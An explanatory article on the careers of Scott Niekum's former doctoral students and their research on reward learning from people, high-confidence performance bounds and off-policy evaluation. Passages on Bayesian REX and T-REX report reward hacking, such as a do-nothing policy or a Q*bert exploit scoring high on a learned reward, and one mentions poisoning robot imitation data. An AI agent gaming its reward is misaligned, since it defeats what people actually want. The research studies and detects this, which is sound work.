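# Former students of Scott Niekum's PeARL and SCALAR labs and their later research

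## The lab, its students and where they went

Scott Niekum is a computer scientist who studies how robots and other machines can learn tasks from people and perform them safely. Niekum ran the Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab (PeARL) at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) from 2015 to 2022 and now directs the Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics Lab (SCALAR) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass Amherst). Seven people finished doctorates under Niekum between 2020 and 2022, and at least two more have since. Two of these nine now run their own university labs. Others work at OpenAI, Sony, Amazon and Alphabet.

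The lab stood out for combining two lines of research. It studied how to infer what people want from their actions and preferences, and how to prove limits on how badly the learned behaviour could turn out. Its former students have continued these two lines to very different degrees.

### How a machine learns from a person

A robot clearing a dinner table repeatedly picks an action based on its situation, such as where the plates and its arm are. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick. A *reward function* gives a numerical score for how good each situation or action is, such as one point for a plate in the dishwasher and minus fifty for a broken glass. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the robot learns a policy by trial and error, trying to collect as much reward as it can over time.

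People have to write that reward function, and they are bad at it. For example, a reward based only on plates moved per minute favours throwing them. *Imitation learning* avoids the problem by having the robot learn its policy from demonstrations of the task. In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the robot first infers the reward function that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing, then learns a policy for that reward. Inferring the goal can help the robot handle a table it has never seen, or even outdo a clumsy demonstrator. But different rewards can explain the same demonstration. A person who carries glasses slowly may care about the glasses or may just be tired.

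A person can also teach by judging. In *preference-based reward learning* the person looks at two behaviours, picks the better one, and an algorithm fits a reward function to many such choices. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(R(A))}{\exp(R(A)) + \exp(R(B))}$$

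R(A) is A's reward, added up over the whole behaviour. If the totals for A and B are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(R(A)) leaves only the difference R(A) − R(B), so a lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance and a lead of 3 about 95%. Fitting means adjusting R to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change the probability, so people's choices can't determine where zero lies on the scale. The formula is also only right if people compare total reward and err less often as the gap widens, and they may not.

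A *direct alignment algorithm* trains a model, typically a language model, on preferences without first fitting a separate reward model. *Implicit feedback* is information people give without meaning to teach, such as a glance at the cup a robot should pick up next or a wince when it drops one.

Running an untested policy on the robot could break the glasses. *Off-policy evaluation* instead estimates how well a policy would do from data gathered by another policy, called the *behaviour policy*. Voloshin, Le and colleagues, in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, call it a key problem in many safety-critical applications. The estimate may be far off, so a careful engineer also wants a *high-confidence bound*, which is a limit on how badly the policy can do that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. An example is "With 95% probability,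 this robot breaks a glass on at most one evening in fifty." The assumptions matter as much as the percentage, because the 95% means very little if the bound rests on a wrong model of the demonstrator.

### From Austin to Amherst

Niekum earned his doctorate at UMass Amherst in 2013 under Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University before starting at UT Austin in August 2015. He returned to UMass Amherst in September 2022.

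In Austin, PeARL organised its work around three questions. The first was how human demonstrations and interactions can give a robot a head start. Showing a robot a task is faster than programming it, which takes specialists, but the robot then has to divide continuous motion into steps, understand the context and generalise from a few examples. Language, gestures and gaze might help. The second question was how robots can improve their own understanding by acting in the world, since no human demonstration fits a robot's particular body or fills its particular gaps in knowledge. The third was how robots can learn from mixed and noisy interactions and still give strong probabilistic guarantees of correctness and safety. The lab's examples were disposing of hazardous material, and getting steadily better at clearing a dinner table with a high probability of no collisions or spills during learning.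 The lab also wanted methods that need little enough data to work on real robots, where guarantees tend to be harder to obtain.

That list of questions probably dates from between autumn 2017, when Caleb Chuck joined the lab, and August 2019, when Josiah Hanna finished a doctorate, because the same web page lists both as PhD students. In the first UMass Amherst version, Niekum kept the questions almost word for word, but changed "robots" to "agents" in the question about guarantees and added a concern about whether inferred objectives match what people want. The word "alignment" came late, though the question about guarantees was there from early on. On the current UMass Amherst homepage, Niekum, now a full professor and an Amazon Scholar at Amazon Robotics, describes the aim as making AI systems in general well aligned with human objectives and safe to deploy, in settings from large language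 models to robotics. The university directory page, UMass Amherst's *Scott Niekum*, gives the older aim of getting personal robots into homes and workplaces with little help from experts.

Niekum gives a reason for working this way in *Scott Niekum*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. He argues that many safety problems can't be patched afterwards, so researchers should build in risk-aware learning and support for auditing at the design stage, before the underlying technology and the habits around it become hard to change.

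The lab always worked on more than guarantees, as its funding shows. Niekum's CV, which has entries up to 2024, lists a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant of $470,000 for "High Confidence, Efficient Learning Under Rich Task Specifications" from 2016, an NSF CAREER award of $524,605 for safe and efficient robot learning from demonstration, and $100,000 from UT Austin for "Probabilistically Safe and Correct Imitation Learning". The two largest awards were for other work. The Army gave $1,594,000 for research on search by people and AI together, and the NSF gave $1,378,736 for research on teams of different robots in long-term use around people.

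Dividing people into "PeARL students" and "SCALAR students" would be misleading for those whose time with Niekum spanned his move from Austin to Amherst. He kept an adjunct post in Austin while directing SCALAR, according to UT Austin's *Scott Niekum*, and in 2024 was still supervising three UT Austin doctoral students alongside two new ones at Amherst, Sylee Dandekar and Yaswanth Chittepu. The directory page still lists the Amherst lab as PeARL.

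### The doctoral students

Daniel Brown was the first to finish, in 2020. Brown spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher with Anca Dragan and Ken Goldberg at the University of California, Berkeley, then became an assistant professor at the University of Utah. Yuchen Cui is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The UCLA Robot Intelligence Lab describes her subject as efficient robot learning from human interactions. Akanksha Saran went into industrial research, first at Microsoft and then at Sony AI.

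Harshit Sikchi, who names Niekum and Amy Zhang as co-advisers, is a research scientist at OpenAI. The only evidence of Prasoon Goyal's current job is The Org's *Prasoon Goyal*, a page in a third-party business directory that lists Goyal as an applied scientist at Amazon since 2022. This is a weak source, though nothing contradicts it.

Ajinkya Jain works at Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics software company, on a research team under Stefan Schaal. Jain credits two advisers, Niekum and the mechanical engineer Ashish Deshpande, but Niekum's CV lists no co-adviser for Jain. The difference may not mean much, since Jain's degree was in mechanical engineering and Niekum was in computer science. According to Jain's résumé, the job at Intrinsic began in November 2022, more than a year after the doctorate. A contact address at Vicarious, another robotics company, suggests that Jain was there for at least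 part of that time.

No good public source gives a current position for Wonjoon Goo or Mincheol Kim. Deshpande's group, the ReNeu Robotics Lab, lists Kim among the graduate students under *Former Members*.

| Student | Supervisor(s) | Dissertation | First post | Latest known post | Source and date for latest post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Brown | Niekum | *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) | Postdoc, UC Berkeley, 2020–2022 | Assistant professor, University of Utah, since 2022 | Brown, 2026 |
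| Yuchen Cui | Niekum | *Efficient Algorithms for Low-Effort Human Teaching of Robots* (2021) | Not established | Assistant professor, UCLA | UCLA Robot Intelligence Lab, 2025 |
| Akanksha Saran | Niekum, Andrea Thomaz | *Leveraging Multimodal Human Cues to Enhance Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2021) | Postdoc, Microsoft Research | Research scientist, Sony AI | Undated |
| Prasoon Goyal | Niekum, Raymond Mooney | *Using Natural Language to Aid Task Specification in Sequential Decision Making Problems* (2022) | Applied scientist, Amazon, from 2022 | Same | The Org, undated |
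| Harshit Sikchi | Niekum, Amy Zhang | Title not established | OpenAI, as far as known | Research scientist, OpenAI | Sikchi, 2025 |
| Wonjoon Goo | Niekum | *Imitation Learning with Auxiliary, Suboptimal, and Task-Agnostic Data* (2022) | No good source | No good source | None |
| Ajinkya Jain | Niekum (Jain adds Ashish Deshpande) | *Learning and Leveraging Kinematics for Robot Motion Planning Under Uncertainty* (2021) | Probably Vicarious | Senior software engineer (research), Intrinsic, since October 2023 | Jain, undated |
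| Mincheol Kim | Niekum, Ashish Deshpande | *Reliable, Robust, and Adaptable Dexterous Manipulation via Mechanical and Computational Optimization* (2022) | No good source | No good source | None |

Among the lab's graduates, its interest in guarantees probably appears mainly in Brown's work. Of the seven known dissertation titles, only Brown's contains the word "safe". Cui, Saran and Goyal wrote about making it easier for people to convey a task, through low-effort teaching, gaze and other cues, or language. Jain and Kim worked on how robots handle objects, and Goo on learning from imperfect data. Titles are a crude measure, though, and the students also wrote across these lines. Cui and Brown, for example, published together in 2018 on choosing a robot's questions according to risk.

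Caleb Chuck, who became a PhD student in 2017, received a doctorate from UT Austin in 2024 and is now a postdoc with Benjamin Eysenbach, according to Princeton Computer Science's *Caleb Chuck*. Christina Yuan began in autumn 2020 and was still listed as a student in Niekum's 2024 CV, but no good source shows whether Yuan has finished the doctorate. Niekum has kept publishing with some students after they graduated. ML Anthology's *Niekum, Scott*, a publication index, lists papers by Niekum with both Chuck and Sikchi in 2025 and another with Sikchi in 2026.

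### Josiah Hanna, an affiliate

Josiah Hanna was a student of Peter Stone, also at UT Austin, rather than of Niekum. Hanna and Stone agree on this, and Stone's list of graduates, UT Austin's *Students*, has Hanna finishing in August 2019. Hanna is easily mistaken for Niekum's student because PeARL's people page included Hanna. The listing was under "Lab affiliates", a heading for people who worked with the lab but had a main supervisor elsewhere. Membership on that page was generally loose. For example, Reymundo Gutierrez appeared under "Students" but is not among the doctoral students in Niekum's CV.

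Niekum sat on Hanna's thesis committee, and the two wrote five papers together between 2017 and 2024. Two are journal versions of earlier conference papers, so the count slightly overstates how much they collaborated. All five are about off-policy evaluation or closely related ways of estimating how good a policy is, and Stone co-authored all of them.

Hanna's dissertation was about getting RL to work with less data. Hanna's defence slides, *Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy and Simulated Data*, open with examples of what learning by trial and error can require: 50 million actions, 21 days and millions of games, a year and a half of compute. Hanna pointed out that *on-policy* methods use only data from the current policy, so the old data goes to waste each time the policy changes. Reusing it takes the same kind of correction as off-policy evaluation, which is how the thesis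 came to overlap with the lab's interest in safety.

After the doctorate, Hanna spent 18 months as a postdoctoral researcher with Stefano Albrecht at the University of Edinburgh while consulting for the self-driving company FiveAI. Hanna has been an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison since August 2021.

### Courses, grants and a second generation of students

Brown has done the most to teach the lab's subjects elsewhere. The University of Utah lists Brown's group as the Aligned, Robust, and Interactive Autonomy (ARIA) Lab, a name much like SCALAR's. On a University of Utah homepage, Brown lists robot learning under uncertainty, reward inference from human input and AI safety as research themes, and names high-confidence bounds on performance first among the methods.

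Brown taught a course called Human-AI Alignment to undergraduate and graduate students at Utah in autumn 2022 and autumn 2023. For later terms, Brown's CV lists only general courses in artificial intelligence. Brown has also taught human-in-the-loop machine learning and alignment to groups of up to 30 Utah faculty from other fields.

Brown's own list of grants includes three awards related to alignment and guarantees, totaling about $611,000. The NSF awarded $439,425 for 2024 to 2027 for "High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty", a title that shows clear continuity with that of Niekum's 2016 NSF grant. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded much work on AI risk, gave $140,000 for "Value Alignment of AI Systems" in 2023–2024 and a further $31,773 for course development. Brown's share of a single surgical-robotics project is larger, at $765,762,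 so alignment and guarantees are a real but minority part of what Utah's ARIA Lab is funded to do.

Records of teaching and funding are good evidence that a subject continued, but poor evidence of why. Brown had worked for two years with Dragan, who studies many of the same questions, before teaching the alignment course. Interest in alignment was also rising across the field at the time, and a student who already cared about guarantees might have chosen PeARL for that reason. Brown has also continued to research robot swarms, a subject Brown took up independently of Niekum during a master's degree at Brigham Young University.

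Brown's publications from before Austin deal with swarms and search problems. The earliest on inferring rewards from demonstrations is a 2017 workshop paper with Niekum on probabilistic safety bounds. So Brown probably took up the subject at PeARL, though this doesn't show why Brown continued with it.

Brown's students are harder to identify. His CV lists 12 undergraduates from a university research programme and six first-year students from another scheme, but no doctoral students. Connor Mattson and Akansha Kalra are each first author on multiple papers from Utah. Mattson's are on swarms and reward learning, and Kalra's are on interpretable rewards and attacks on imitation learning. Co-authorship doesn't establish who supervised them. Two of the undergraduates, Ethan Gilmore and Duc La, co-authored a paper with Kalra and Brown about poisoning the data used to train robots by imitation.

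Hanna's records are more complete and suggest a focus on evaluation, with little work on learning rewards from people. The NSF awarded Hanna $569,138 for 2024 to 2027 for active testing of RL agents, and two earlier grants of just under $100,000 each paid for work on judging policies from existing data. Hanna lists six current doctoral students in *Students*. Brahma Pavse works on offline policy evaluation, Nicholas Corrado works on data efficiency, and Adam Labiosa, Yunfu Deng, Abhinav Harish and Will Cong combine RL with robotics. Before Pavse came to Wisconsin, Niekum sat on the committees for his undergraduate and master's theses in Austin. Subhojyoti Mukherjee, whom Hanna supervised jointly with Rob Nowak and Qiaomin Xie, defended a dissertation in February 2025 on collecting data for policy evaluation, multi-task learning and language model alignment, then went to Adobe.

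Cui's group is younger. In 2025 its public list had two master's students, eight undergraduates and no doctoral students. Metin Alp Dogan, one of the master's students, specialises in inverse reinforcement learning and has a background in surgical robotics. William Jiang, an undergraduate, trains robot policies on gaze data from Meta's Aria glasses. PeARL had also studied what a robot can learn from where a person looks.

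## Guarantees about learned behaviour: theory and simulated tests

Brown and Hanna have both spent years on bounds on how well untested policies will perform. Brown studies problems where the reward function isn't specified, so the robot can't be sure what counts as doing well. Hanna works with data that already include the rewards, and asks how much reward a new policy would collect.

### Bounding the loss when the reward is unknown

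*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) presents a method that uses a handful of demonstrations to compute a limit on how far a robot falls short of the best possible policy, judged by what the demonstrator wanted. Brown and Niekum give the example of a hospital robot that people have shown how to get patients out of bed. The hospital would want such a limit before trusting the robot with a real patient.

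The method needs a model of how people demonstrate. It assumes that they usually pick good actions and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If the true reward function is R, the probability that the demonstrator picks action a in situation s is

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(c\,Q_R(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(c\,Q_R(s,b))}$$

Q is the total reward from taking action a and acting perfectly afterwards, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The number c measures how reliable the demonstrator is. At c = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and when c is very large they almost never make mistakes.

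Bayes' rule assigns more probability to reward functions that make the demonstrated actions likely. The algorithm samples, say, 100 reward functions from the resulting distribution. For each one, it computes the loss, which is the most reward any policy could earn minus what the robot's policy would earn. The 95th smallest loss is an estimate of the loss that the robot will stay within with 95% probability.

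That estimate could be too low by chance, since 100 samples isn't many. Brown and Niekum therefore go further up the list. For N samples, a percentile α and a chosen level of confidence, they take the loss at position

$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + z\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil$$

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 100 samples and α = 0.95, this is the 99th loss. With 1,000 samples it is the 961st, so more computing brings the bound closer to the true 95th percentile. More computing does nothing about a wrong model of the demonstrator.

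Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grid worlds, where a simulated agent crosses terrain with unknown penalties. The bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and the true loss was below it in 98% of trials. An older bound by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the guarantee the new one gave after one.

Much of that gain comes from assuming a model of how people make mistakes, which the older bound doesn't need. The simulated demonstrators also suited the new method well, because they acted perfectly and the algorithm used a high value of c.

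A driving test shows the benefit of the extra assumptions. Given one demonstration of collision-free driving, the new bound correctly ranked three policies: one that drove safely but preferred the right lane, one that changed lanes without regard to other cars, and one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound, which compared only how often each policy visited each lane or hit a car, ranked the safe policy last because the demonstrator hadn't favoured the right lane.

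Brown and Niekum then made the simulated demonstrator act at random 20% of the time. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 still gave accurate bounds, but at c = 50 the bound was often lower than the true loss. If two actions differ in value by 0.1, the model gives the better one a 73% probability of being chosen when c = 10, and more than 99% when c = 50. At c = 50 a mistake is therefore almost impossible under the model, so the algorithm favours rewards that make the mistaken action a good one. The risk of misjudging the demonstrator is the main objection to all bounds of this kind, and Brown and Niekum left the choice of c to future work.

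### Learning from bad demonstrations

The 2017 method was also slow because it had to solve the whole task again for every reward function it evaluated, which is fine for a small grid but impractical for a video game. The solution came from separate work on how to learn from people who do a task badly.

Ordinary IRL infers a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, so a robot trained on poor demonstrations performs poorly. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) instead infers a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. If three clumsy runs cover 10, 20 and 30 metres, and someone ranks the longer runs higher, a reward that rises with distance fits the ranking. A robot maximising that reward would try to go farther than 30 metres.

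In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used the Bradley–Terry model to fit a neural network reward function to ranked demonstrations. They cut a dozen demonstrations into short clips to get thousands of comparisons, then trained a policy on the learned reward.

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, with 12 ranked demonstrations for each game. In Breakout it scored 221, against 32 for the best demonstration. T-REX's scores are the best averages from three training runs, so a typical run would probably do worse. In Hero, the exception, it scored 0 against 13,235. In Q\*bert it scored 32,346 against 800, but this is weak evidence that it learned the game's goal, because the learned reward correlated poorly with the real score and the policy had found a repeatable way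 to lure an enemy off the edge.

Those demonstrations came from partly trained game-playing programs and were ranked by their true scores. When online workers ranked the recordings instead, their rankings were 63% to 88% accurate, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the human ranking altogether. Their method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then adds more and more random actions to it. It assumes that the noisier runs are worse and feeds that ranking to T-REX. The same paper proves a condition under which the learned policy must beat the average demonstration:

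$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best policy. On the right, ε_Φ measures how much the learned policy's behaviour differs from the best policy's, and ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in the learned reward in any situation. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, the condition multiplies that largest error by 200, so small errors matter a lot. The condition explains when the method should work, but it can't guarantee that a particular robot will meet it, because both sides depend on the true reward and so nobody can check them on a real task.

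*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a rival method, also questions the noise assumption, arguing that more noise may not steadily worsen performance in complex tasks. It criticises T-REX for needing expert rankings, and both methods for training on a fixed learned reward, which can go wrong in situations the demonstrations never covered.

### Making the bound fast enough for video games

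Bayesian REX, introduced in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020), combined the rankings with the earlier bound. It tests a candidate reward by adding it up over each demonstration and checking whether the totals fit the ranking, which doesn't require solving the task.

They also trained a network to summarise each game screen as 64 numbers, then froze it. A reward function became a set of 64 weights on those numbers. They could add up the summaries for each demonstration once, and after that, evaluating each new candidate reward function took only a few multiplications. The same method can evaluate a policy under every sampled reward. Generating 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop, while the older approach needed more than ten hours of training for a single sample.

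However, the older, slower approach was clearly better in small grid worlds with more than five perfect demonstrations and no rankings. The faster approach also assumes that the frozen network captures what matters, since no choice of weights can express uncertainty about something the 64 numbers leave out.

The lower bound on a policy's total reward is the 5th percentile across the sampled reward functions. Its most interesting use was detecting *reward hacking*, where a policy earns a high learned reward without doing what people want. Brown and colleagues compared ordinary policies with one that made games last a very long time by doing nothing.

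| Game | Policy | Average predicted reward | 5th percentile | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best ordinary policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Worst ordinary policy | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Breakout | Trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing had the highest average but a very low 5th percentile, so the bound identified it as risky. The bound failed in Breakout, where a policy that actually scored 401 looked far riskier than doing nothing, and doing nothing looked slightly safer than the worst ordinary policy. The best Breakout demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings contained no evidence about play that scored as high as 401. Brown and colleagues then added one recording of each misjudged policy, ranked correctly, and the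 good policy's 5th percentile rose to 289.1 while the do-nothing policy's fell to −13.5. This corrected the errors, but someone had to notice the two policies and know which was better.

### Has the robot seen enough?

Brown and Niekum suggested in 2017 that a robot could ask for more demonstrations if the bound on its loss was too loose. At Utah, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) turned this suggestion into a stopping rule in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They express the robot's loss as a percentage of the gap between the best policy and a random one. If the best policy earns 100, a random one 20 and the robot 84, the loss is 16/80, or 20%. People can set a limit on a percentage much more easily than on raw reward units. The robot stops asking for demonstrations once the bound on its loss falls below the limit. The University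 of Utah's *Publications* lists the 2024 conference version as a finalist for a best paper award.

Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones in four simulated tasks. One simpler rule stops when the robot's policy stays the same over several new demonstrations. The other holds back some demonstrations and stops when the policy matches them. In the grid and driving tasks, the new rule was almost always right about when to stop, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the rule that holds some back. Stopping when the policy stayed the same took even fewer demonstrations in those tasks but was much less accurate, because a policy can stay the same when new demonstrations merely repeat earlier ones.

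Eleven people from the university campus then taught simulated agents through a website, without knowing which rule was running. The limit on loss was 30%.

| Stopping rule | Share of grid states shown | Share of driving states shown | Grid rating (1–5) | Driving rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on loss | 22% | 25% | 4.31 | 4.15 |
| Policy has settled | 45% | 69% | 3.47 | 3.00 |
| Held-back test | 64% | 60% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

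The saving in teaching effort was statistically significant, which is good evidence that the rule spares people work. The difference in ratings wasn't significant, so the evidence that people prefer the result is weak. The study also tested only eleven people on two small tasks, and its findings may not hold for a robot in a kitchen.

The study helps a little with the objection about modelling people. The rule worked even though about 14% of the participants' grid demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations were suboptimal. In a separate simulation, false declarations that the robot had seen enough stayed below 5% until about a fifth of demonstrations were suboptimal. But the method assumes that the robot and the person describe the world with the same features. If a person cares about noise and the robot has no feature for noise, more demonstrations won't fix the bound. Trinh and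 colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and point to research on aligning features. They also suggest estimating each person's reliability before teaching starts.

ARIA Lab's *Research*, an undated page from Brown's Utah group, still lists demonstration sufficiency and high-confidence guarantees among current projects.

### Surgical robots that ask for help

In Brown's recent surgical work, the surgeon's goal is clear, but it is uncertain whether the robot can achieve it on a particular piece of tissue. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of a network in simulation, each from a different random start, to move tissue into a target shape. When the copies disagree, the robot is probably facing something unfamiliar.

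The amount of disagreement was a poor warning sign of failure. The change in disagreement after the first movement was a much better one, since disagreement tended to fall more sharply in trials that succeeded. The team set a threshold using 30 trials on chicken, then ran 20 new trials on chicken and 20 on beef with a real surgical robot. The robot would have failed in 52.5% of these 40 trials if it had acted alone. Failures fell to 5% when a person took over whenever the change in disagreement about position crossed the threshold.

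That 5% is the combined result for the robot and the person. The person took over in 23 of the 40 trials, including 4 in which the robot would have succeeded. The system missed 2 failures. On a two-armed task, the same threshold triggered requests for help in 7 of 10 trials when only 1 needed it, so the threshold would need recalibrating for each new task.

The method gives a useful warning but not a high-confidence bound, because it doesn't give a probability that the next operation will go well. In *Agreement Volatility*, Thompson, Jordan and colleagues (2025) later used a refined measure that also determines when the robot should take back control. This reduced reliance on human help by 10% compared with using disagreement alone.

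### Judging one policy from another's data

Hanna's work with Niekum and Stone used *importance sampling*, a standard method for off-policy evaluation. It weights each recorded outcome by the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the behaviour policy.

Suppose a behaviour policy picks A or B with equal probability, where A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. The new policy would pick A 80% of the time, so its true value is 0.80. Ten trials of the behaviour policy happen to contain six As, one more than expected. Each A gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the estimate is 6 × 1.6 / 10 = 0.96. The method is unbiased, since the estimates would average 0.80 over many sets of ten trials.

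If we ignore the known 50/50 behaviour policy and use the 60% observed in the data instead, each A gets a weight of 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, and the estimate is 6 × 1.33 / 10 = 0.80, which is exactly right. With four As, the weight would be 0.8/0.4 = 2 and the estimate would again be 4 × 2 / 10 = 0.80. Using the observed frequency corrects for chance variation in which actions were taken. It doesn't correct for chance variation in the payoffs, which this example leaves out, and it fails if the data contain no As.

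Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that using an estimated behaviour policy often reduces error in longer tasks too. The estimate has to come from the same data used for the evaluation, because a separate data set would have different random sampling error. With plenty of data, it can help to estimate a behaviour policy that depends on past events even when the real one ignores them. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) examines this puzzling result.

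Errors in the estimated probabilities also multiply over longer tasks, because the weight for a whole episode is the product of the weights at each step. If the estimates are 5% too low at each of 50 steps, the final weight is 13 times too large. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that the bias from a wrong estimate can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Estimating the probabilities helps cancel luck, but it may do more harm than good if the model can't represent how the behaviour policy chose its actions.

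### Choosing which data to collect

An evaluator who can choose the behaviour policy can do even better. In the example, a policy that always picks A gives every trial a weight of 0.8 and a payoff of 1, so each trial yields exactly 0.80. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (2017) shows that a policy that gives the exact value on every trial exists whenever actions have predictable results and all payoffs are positive. The evaluator doesn't yet know enough to find that policy (for example, that B's payoff is 0), so the method improves the behaviour policy gradually. In *Publications*, Hanna lists a 2024 journal version with a formula for the best behaviour policy and two algorithms that search for it.

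This approach can be unsafe because the most informative policy tends to make rare, extreme outcomes more frequent. To measure how often a car crashes, for example, it may help to drive in ways that make crashes more likely.

SaVeR, a 2024 method by Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, requires the total cost of collecting data to stay within a fixed factor of what a default policy would have cost. It assumes that the default's expected cost is known. They proved that in some problems no algorithm can collect data efficiently within that limit, even with full knowledge of the problem. For the rest, they gave an algorithm with a bound on its error. The theory covers tasks with few enough situations to list, and they tested the method in simulation.

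Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning (CEOPL), which Hanna published with Hager Radi Abdelwahed and Matthew Taylor in 2024, is the Wisconsin method that bears most directly on whether to deploy a policy. It learns a policy from one part of the existing data and tests it on the rest. To get a cautious estimate, it resamples the test data many times, estimates the policy's value each time and takes a low percentile of the results. The operator deploys the policy only if this estimate beats a baseline, so the chance of deploying a policy worse than the baseline should be about δ, a risk level the operator chooses. The team tested the method on several tasks and on real medical data.

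Resampling is only approximate, and it can't reveal what the data never contained. Suppose A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of −10, but the data came from a policy that always picks A. A new policy that picks B 20% of the time has a true value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. Every resample would give 0.80, so the method would report a bad policy as good with no visible uncertainty. Brown's bounds depend on a good model of the person, and Hanna's depend on data that cover what the new policy would do. Hanna's also assume the recorded rewards are correct, so they can't detect a reward that measures the wrong thing.

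Evaluation is only part of what Hanna's group does. A 2024 overview divides its work into confidence in learned behaviour, learning from less data, and difficult test problems. Hanna describes the overall goal as autonomous agents that learn from limited experience. The two 2025 papers on Hanna's list are about robot soccer, not guarantees. One describes a system that combined RL with conventional robot software and won a division of the 2024 RoboCup competition, and the other describes training teams of robots in simplified simulators. The list has no papers from 2026, but it may be out of date.

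## Studies of people teaching and using machines

Brown's bounds assume that people choose actions according to a formula. Yuchen Cui and Akanksha Saran have mostly measured what people do, such as where they look, or how their faces move when a robot makes a mistake. Their user studies usually involve a few dozen people at most and produce success rates and survey answers rather than bounds.

### Estimating rewards from faces

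People often react to machines without meaning to teach them, for example by scowling at a robot vacuum cleaner. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate reward from such reactions. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's score, which gave them a reason to care how it did. They knew their reactions were being recorded but had not been asked to teach the taxi.

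The team first checked whether the faces carried enough information. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the taxi's objects disguised and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value. They scored each ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. A ranking that puts two of the three pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order scores (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The six averaged 0.21, and only one of them, at 0.57, clearly beat guessing, so the faces did carry information, but most of the six couldn't read it reliably.

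The automated version measures head position and facial muscle movements in each video frame. People sometimes anticipate an event or react late, so a neural network takes measurements from before and after each event and estimates the probabilities that it was worth +6, −1 and −5. Combining these estimates over an episode gives the most probable ranking.

On held-back recordings of the same 17 people, the network ranked the objects significantly better than guessing. Ten new people then watched a taxi that changed its policy live in response to their faces. The taxi outscored a random policy in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring a reward ranking that leads to the best driving. Beating a random policy is a weak test, and ranking three objects is far easier than working out what someone wants from a household robot.

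Because the network's only input is the face, the team could also test it on another task. Fourteen of the original participants had watched a robot arm that earned points for recycling cans and lost points for recycling anything else. The network's ranking of eight arm movements had a τ of 0.70. This is good evidence that some reactions carry over between tasks, but the ranking relied on pooled reactions from people whose faces were already in the training data.

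The participants sat in an isolated room with nothing else to watch. At home, a robot would first have to work out whether a person's frown had anything to do with the robot. Cui and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and warned that the method could be misused to read people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent.

### Correcting a robot as it moves

At Stanford, Cui studied feedback that people give on purpose. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) describes LILAC, a system that lets people correct a robot arm in words while steering it with a joystick. The arm can move in three directions and rotate in three ways, but the joystick has only two axes. LILAC learns from demonstrations what those two axes should do for a given instruction. After the instruction "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick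 moves the arm towards the book and then the shelf. If the book arrives crooked, the person says "tilt down a little bit", and the stick then controls the tilt.

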